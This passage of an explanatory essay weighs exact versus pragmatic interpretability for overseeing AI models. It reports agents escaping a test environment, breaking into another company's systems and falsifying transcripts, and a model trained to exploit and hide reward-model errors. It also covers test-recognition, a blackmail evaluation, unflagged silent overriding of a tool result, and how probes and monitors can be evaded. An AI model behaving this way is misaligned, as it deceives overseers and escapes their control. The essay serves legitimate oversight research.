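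Failing the test is more informative. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms alone add up to more than the loss of a uniform guess, so no amount of test data could produce a certificate. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors more. In GPT-2 Small, the bounds were similar at all layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. Some SAEs may have been trained with a different rule and might do better with it.

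Bounding the model's loss doesn't require an SAE. Hoeffding's inequality bounds Llama-3-8B's loss at 5.59 bits when applied directly, compared with 8.24 bits through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they aim to test whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. For that purpose, ε is the most useful of the three terms, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it too.

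The certificate covers predictive loss, not what the features mean. Randomly swapping all the features' labels would change none of the three terms. In a different test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the feature strengths on each input but assigned them to the wrong features. The loss rose sharply in all three models, which shows that the reconstruction depends on the directions the SAE has learned. They point out that directions nobody could interpret would be just as sensitive to this change.

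### Bounds that hold under rewording

A safety reviewer who relies on an SAE's features needs them to be reliable on unusual wordings too, which an average over ordinary text can't guarantee. Ladner and Althoff therefore study worst cases over rewordings of a sentence. They record the activation at one word for each rewording and draw the smallest box containing them all. Then they look for the point in the box where the 20 strongest features differ most from those of the original sentence.

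The table shows the overlap averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists of 20, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Stand-in | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
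| Gemma 2 2B SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

These figures can overstate how wrong the explanation is on actual rewordings, because the box also contains activations that no rewording produces. A search can also miss the worst point in the box, so the largest error there may be greater than reported.

Stable features are not enough to make an explanation faithful. An SAE that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap of 1 and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the reconstruction error. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if

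‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder the condition is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. The smallest δ that works is usually too hard to compute, so they bracket it. A search for bad points gives a lower limit, and a verification program gives a proved upper limit by calculating a set that is certain to contain every possible error.

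The calculated set is often too large. For the small network with both inputs between 0 and 1, each neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. A simple calculation that treats the neurons separately gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never on together. Better programs track some of the dependencies between neurons, but not all.

In GPT-2, the proved bound for the SAE at layer 1 was below 1. Both the proved bounds and the errors found by the search grew in later layers, so the growth in the bounds isn't only an artefact of the verification program. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 with a loss that also penalises the size of the calculated error set. This verification-aware training lowered the proved bound by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but it made reconstruction somewhat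 less accurate on ordinary sentences.

The bound was still loose after a 90% reduction. Its median after retraining was about 50, although in a typical test sentence the rewordings kept every coordinate within about 0.7 of the centre of the box. The effect of retraining also depended on the size of the box. Retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 when Ladner and Althoff let every coordinate vary by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they allowed only 0.01.

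Even after retraining, they could prove for only 2 to 3 of the 20 strongest features that each would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The proof may be too cautious, or the features may really change, and these two causes are hard to separate. If the features do change, the SAE isn't necessarily at fault, because the model's own predictions also change under some of the rewordings. Ladner and Althoff think this fragility is a reasonable explanation for the low number.

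The method also works on a larger SAE with 131,072 features, for Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 1, the median worst-case error lies between 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for a full rewrite. The wider interval shows that the proofs quickly lose precision as the set of inputs grows.

All these guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build the box for each layer from sampled activations, so they haven't proved that every activation the earlier layers could produce lies inside it. To cover the whole model, the set of possible outputs from each block would have to fit inside the input box of the next. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, the box is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also note that an SAE with too few features may lack one for some unsafe behaviour, in which case a reviewer would never see that behaviour.

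### Heuristic arguments

A worst-case proof has to allow for coincidences, such as a hundred errors that all have the same sign. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose assuming that such coincidences don't happen without a reason. Two quantities count as independent until somebody gives an argument that they are related. Under this presumption, a hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs typically total about 1, and nobody has to prove that they cancel.

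They call an algorithm that reasons in this way a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns an estimate. Suppose we want to know how often both neurons of the small network are on, and we know only that each is on for half of the inputs. If we assume they are independent, our first estimate is 0.25. If we then learn that h₁ is on only when x₁ > x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ > x₁, the estimate drops to 0. A heuristic estimate is always open to revision like this, unlike a valid proof, which new information can't overturn.

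Mathematicians already reason like this informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) recounts that Terence Tao used the presumption of independence in 2012 to argue for the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. But in 2022 there was no formal framework for representing or checking such arguments. Christiano and colleagues offered one formalisation based on joint cumulants, which measure how several variables depend on one another. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance, which is zero if they are independent. Christiano and colleagues listed as an open problem how to formalise as many convincing arguments as possible.

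It is hard to say what makes an estimator reasonable when its estimates carry no guarantee. In ordinary probability, the law of iterated expectations requires today's estimate to equal the average of the estimates we expect to have after learning more. If we expect to revise an estimate upwards, we should raise it now. The 2024 paper looks for a similar law for heuristic estimators. It contrasts these estimators, which rely on the content of arguments, with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

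Christiano and colleagues mainly want to apply these estimators to neural networks. The Alignment Research Center, which pursues this work, also funded the first compact proofs, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing their pessimal ablations with typical-case estimates of this kind. Researchers would then no longer need to explain why errors cancel, but they would lose the protection against cases in which they don't. If one unusual input pushes all hundred errors in the same direction, the total is 10, and an estimator without an argument about that input would still estimate about 1.

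## Does exactness help people oversee large models

People who oversee a large model monitor it in use, audit it before release, look for the causes of incidents and try to show that it never does certain things. An error that makes an explanation useless for one of these tasks may hardly matter for another.

### The error each task can tolerate

A monitor checks a model's text or activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can miss many harmful steps and still be useful if misbehaviour usually takes several. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful steps and an agent needs five of them to do damage. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. False alarms are often harder to tolerate, because somebody has to investigate each one.

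Auditors look for problems that nobody has described yet. They can accept many false leads because they can check each one by another method before acting on it. A missed problem does more harm, because it remains in the model when people start using it.

Investigators of an incident need to explain only one run, but they have to identify the right cause. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, imagines a model that puts a major security vulnerability into monitoring code. The model may only have been confused, and Nanda doubts that anyone will respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Reproducing the run exactly isn't enough, because a local replacement model can do that even with meaningless features. A claim about the cause is also a claim about what the model would have done in different circumstances, so investigators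 have to test it on changed inputs.

People overseeing a large model sometimes can't run it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, so a more exact method of explaining it would have made no difference.

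A claim that something never happens has to hold for every input in a stated set, but the explanation behind it can be approximate. Suppose an output above 10 is dangerous, and an explanation predicts an output of 3 with a proved error of at most 5. The true output is then at most 8, so the input is safe. The explanation fails to show this only if its error has no proved bound, or if the bound is larger than the gap between the predicted output and 10. Amodei hopes for something like this kind of guarantee in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he suggests that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically instead of finding them one at a time.

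### The argument for exactness

The argument for seeking exact or bounded explanations has four premises:

1. Dangerous behaviour may be rare.
2. An approximate explanation that researchers have tested only on samples can miss it.
3. An exact explanation, or one with a proved bound on its error, cannot miss it.
4. People can produce such explanations for the most capable models and use them.

Testing alone cannot rule out rare harmful behaviour. If N independent tests find none, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/N. After a million such tests, the model could still misbehave about 3,000 times in a billion requests.

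That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a capable model may be able to tell the two apart. Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment when Anthropic tested it, but it turned out to be much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Running more tests of the same kind would not have solved this problem.

The second premise is true, but imperfect methods can do more than it suggests. A rare behaviour can leave traces inside a model even on ordinary inputs, and an auditor who finds such a trace doesn't need to find the input that triggers the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The descriptions mentioned these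 errors even for generic prompts, where the model showed none of its odd behaviour.

Finding no trace of misalignment is much weaker evidence than finding one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

The third premise leaves out a step. An exact decomposition contains everything the network computes, but none of its terms comes with the label "deception". To prove that a model never deceives anyone, we would need a function D that equals 1 when the model is deceptive and 0 otherwise, and a proof that

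D(x) = 0 for every input x in a stated set.

We might define deception as stating something while a truth probe classifies it as false. If the probe fails to recognise one kind of falsehood, the deception measure D is 0 for every lie of that kind. Even a flawless proof about D would not rule out those lies, because an exact explanation of the network doesn't correct an inaccurate definition of deception.

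Some useful properties are easy to define. For example, a bank may want to check that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. In a ReLU network, this holds if the weight on income is zero or positive in every full-dimensional linear region, so a complete list of these regions would settle the question. Testing a sample of applicants could miss a region where the weight is negative.

A developer might want to prove that an AI agent never sends data to a server outside an approved list. This property is easy to define, but the developer can enforce it by blocking every other server, without explaining the model. An exact explanation would be most valuable for properties that people can define but can't enforce from outside the model. Many of the behaviors people worry about in language models, such as deception and manipulation, are hard to define and hard to prevent from outside.

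The fourth premise is false today. Lists of linear regions become impossibly long in networks with many inputs, compact proofs cover only toy models, and certificates for language models are loose. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the attempt to understand networks completely, but admits that every current method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest available tests.

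### The argument for imperfect signals

The opposing argument is that a signal with known error rates improves decisions, and that several independent signals improve them further. On this view, developers should collect signals that work on today's models, even if none of them explains a model completely.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent runs involve sabotage, and a signal flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest runs. It flags 80 sabotaged runs and 495 honest ones, so 14% of flagged runs involve sabotage, compared with 1% of all runs. If a second, independent signal has the same error rates, 64 sabotaged runs and about 25 honest ones will get both flags, so 72% of the runs with two flags involve sabotage. The chance that three such signals all miss a sabotaged run is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

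Nobody knows the error rates for the cases that matter most. Researchers can measure how often a probe detects deception they have staged, but these rates may not apply to deception that arises in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about their measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested. They cannot check the measure against the model's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe, and they recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions.

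The signals may also fail together. Suppose that 10% of sabotaged runs leave no trace in the activations that any of the three methods can detect, and that each method independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each method still misses 20% overall, but the chance that all three miss a run is 10.1%, about 13 times as high as for independent signals. Adding more signals of the same kind cannot bring that chance below 10%.

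Two methods can miss the same problem, as happened with the model that had errors in its reward model. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through did not. Researchers who had earlier used sparse autoencoders on the model also found no features for this bias in later layers. Anyone who had applied both methods only at the later layer could have taken their agreement as evidence that the bias was absent.

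Combining signals that fail for different reasons helps oversight more than combining signals that merely use different algorithms. A monitor of written reasoning fails if the model leaves something out of that reasoning or falsifies it. A probe on the activations can still work in those cases, although it has other weaknesses.

Training can also make a signal less accurate. Suppose a probe measures deception along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and developers penalise high readings during training. For the activation (3, 4) the reading is 5. Training can lower it by making the model more honest, or by moving the same information to (4, −3), where the reading is 0, while later layers learn to use it there. In the second case, the reading falls even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

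A commenter on Gao's essay argues that this limits how useful any such signal can be, because using the signal creates an incentive to hide from it. Developers can slow the hiding by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of training against it. Another commenter thinks that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing to oversee. These arguments don't include measurements, so they don't establish how quickly a signal would fail in a real training run.

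Exactness helps with only part of this problem. An exact decomposition would still contain the moved information somewhere, but a researcher who relied on the old label for (0.6, 0.8) would make the same error as the probe.

### Why research teams changed direction

The most influential statement of the pragmatic view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which came from Google DeepMind in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. They now try to solve specific problems they consider critical to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and they measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a longer-term goal. They advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and to design new ones only if these fail.

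Two experiences particularly influenced Nanda. One was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference from the activations seemed to stop the model from treating evaluations as tests, so the researchers could try to measure misalignment again. They did this without reverse-engineering how the model recognises tests. The other experience was the team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team spent the first half of the year trying to improve measures such as reconstruction error, and Nanda doubts they learned much from it. They made more progress once they asked what the method could do.

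In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda predicts that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe, either by looking inside them or by studying only their behaviour. A summary of the essay lists three reasons why interpretability falls short: its methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check results against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around tests of its behaviour. Nanda therefore recommends combining both kinds of method as layers of defence that each catch some failures.

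This is a strong case against relying on interpretability alone, but a weaker one against seeking exactness, because the three reasons concern current methods. A method with a proved error bound would solve the problem of unknown error, though it would still need a definition of deception.

Gao's essay gives two main reasons to keep trying for full understanding. First, it can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this with finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger and discover several false assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

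Gao also argues that the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes one kind of sentence with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which have more than 1,500 channels in total (64 per head). In the weight-sparse transformers from Gao's own team, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to explain, while the earlier researchers worked with an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and adds that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

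One reply to the essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains too much detail for anyone to remember. A person might study only the parts relevant to each question, but to be certain of an answer, they would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the whole model. The commenter once hoped that heuristic arguments would be enough, but became less hopeful partly because models can compensate when researchers remove a component.

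*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach requires methods for looking inside a model to beat simpler methods that take less work, so that research continues because its methods score well on a task, whether or not it has produced any understanding. A comment on DeepMind's post argues that the most important discoveries are almost impossible to justify in advance, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Both criticisms have some merit, but researchers who don't test their methods on a task can spend years on a description that explains less than they think.

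A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team's main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

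These decisions are evidence of what two well-informed teams expect to be useful soon, but they don't settle whether exact explanations of large models are possible. The industry is also still interested in ambitious work. The Information reports that while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, which suggests that ordinary neurons are already readable.

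### What audits have found

Anthropic's auditors found natural language autoencoders useful even though the descriptions they produce contain false claims. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned the language well before the model used it, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

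In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer in advance. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

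In both cases, the descriptions gave the auditors an idea they could check by other means. The training examples are the stronger confirmation, because they don't depend on any method of reading activations. The attribution graph is also derived from the same model's activations, using sparse features, so it could share some errors with the descriptions.

The auditors also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They generated a description for each of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Even if only 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, about 40% of responses would count as aware. This makes ordinary use an important comparison. Only 2 of 50 internal coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

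On 10 of 16 evaluations, the rate was above 5%, and in 7 of these the model never mentioned being tested. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose or fell as expected when they changed the model's activations to make it more or less likely to represent the situation as a test. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model expressed it.

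The audit of the model with the planted flaw is a harder test because it has a known right answer. The model's training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. The agent could always talk to the model, and in different versions of the experiment it could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a search of the training data.

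Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause even without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, they did so well that natural language autoencoders did not improve their results. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents discovered.

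These results measure usefulness more directly than faithfulness. The model that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have learned about the Oxford study from the same documents. It could have mentioned the study partly from memory, even if the activation contained only a hint of it. The auditors would still have found the right cause, but the description would not be a faithful account of the activation. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They based the new rule on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then used it unchanged for all the results.

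In 2025, DeepMind's team announced in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In Nanda's later summary of the findings, the autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that researchers had not expected, but linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

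Reconstruction error could explain part of that disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder in an earlier example rebuilt the activation (4, 3) as (2.88, 3.84). Suppose a concept is present whenever the first coordinate minus the second is positive. This difference is 1 in the original activation but −0.96 in the reconstruction, so the concept is present but appears absent after reconstruction. A probe that reads the original activation can learn to detect the concept from labelled examples, whether or not the autoencoder preserves the difference.

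Nanda thought sparse autoencoders were good for producing unexpected hypotheses, but they did not help Anthropic's agents find an unexpected cause. This may be because the method's usefulness depends on its training data. In an earlier version of the same audit, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on texts that included the invented study, but not with one trained on other texts. An auditor of a new model may not know which texts to include.

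### Would automated proofs change the balance?

AI has made some proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Two of the researchers, Gross and Agrawal, had led the work on compact proofs for small transformers.

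The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's report (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 MB, including inputs that no test had tried. The proofs fill about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

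This weakens one objection to exactness, that proofs take too much expert work. A small program can check the 180 million lines, so people only have to read the statement that Claude proved. Gross and colleagues suspect that errors in a neural network often cancel without any short, readable reason. Even if they're right, a long, unreadable reason could be enough for a proof, if an AI can find it and a computer can check it.

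Verifying a model is harder than verifying code for other reasons. The researchers could automatically convert tests that programmers had already written to define a crash, but no test defines deception in the same way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to represent the system. A proof establishes only that a particular representation of the program satisfies a particular statement.

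The representation also affects how hard a proof is to find. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a formal model can be correct and still make it very difficult to prove anything. Programmers usually divide code into functions with separate purposes, so a prover can deal with one function at a time, but training doesn't divide a network's weights this way. When a proof about code fails because of a bug, someone can often correct a few lines, whereas a failed proof about a network may require developers to retrain the network and then find a new proof.

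Faults can also lie outside what a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow. The fault was in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in, and the proof did not cover the runtime. A proof about a language model's weights would similarly leave out the software that runs the model, the tools the model can use and the people who follow its advice.

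No one has to define a concept such as deception to state that two programs behave the same way. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that translates programs from one proof language to another and generates the statement to prove from the original program, since a correct translation must do what the original does. We could treat an explanation of a neural network in the same way and try to prove that the explanation and the network never differ by more than δ on a chosen set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove this condition for small image classifiers.

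Automated provers might extend such guarantees to larger networks by finding cancellations that current verification programs do not use. Comparing two networks would still be hard in the worst case, though trained networks may be easier to compare. A successful proof would show that an explanation is faithful on those inputs, but not that the model is safe. For oversight, someone would still have to search the explanation for dangerous behaviour and be able to recognise it.
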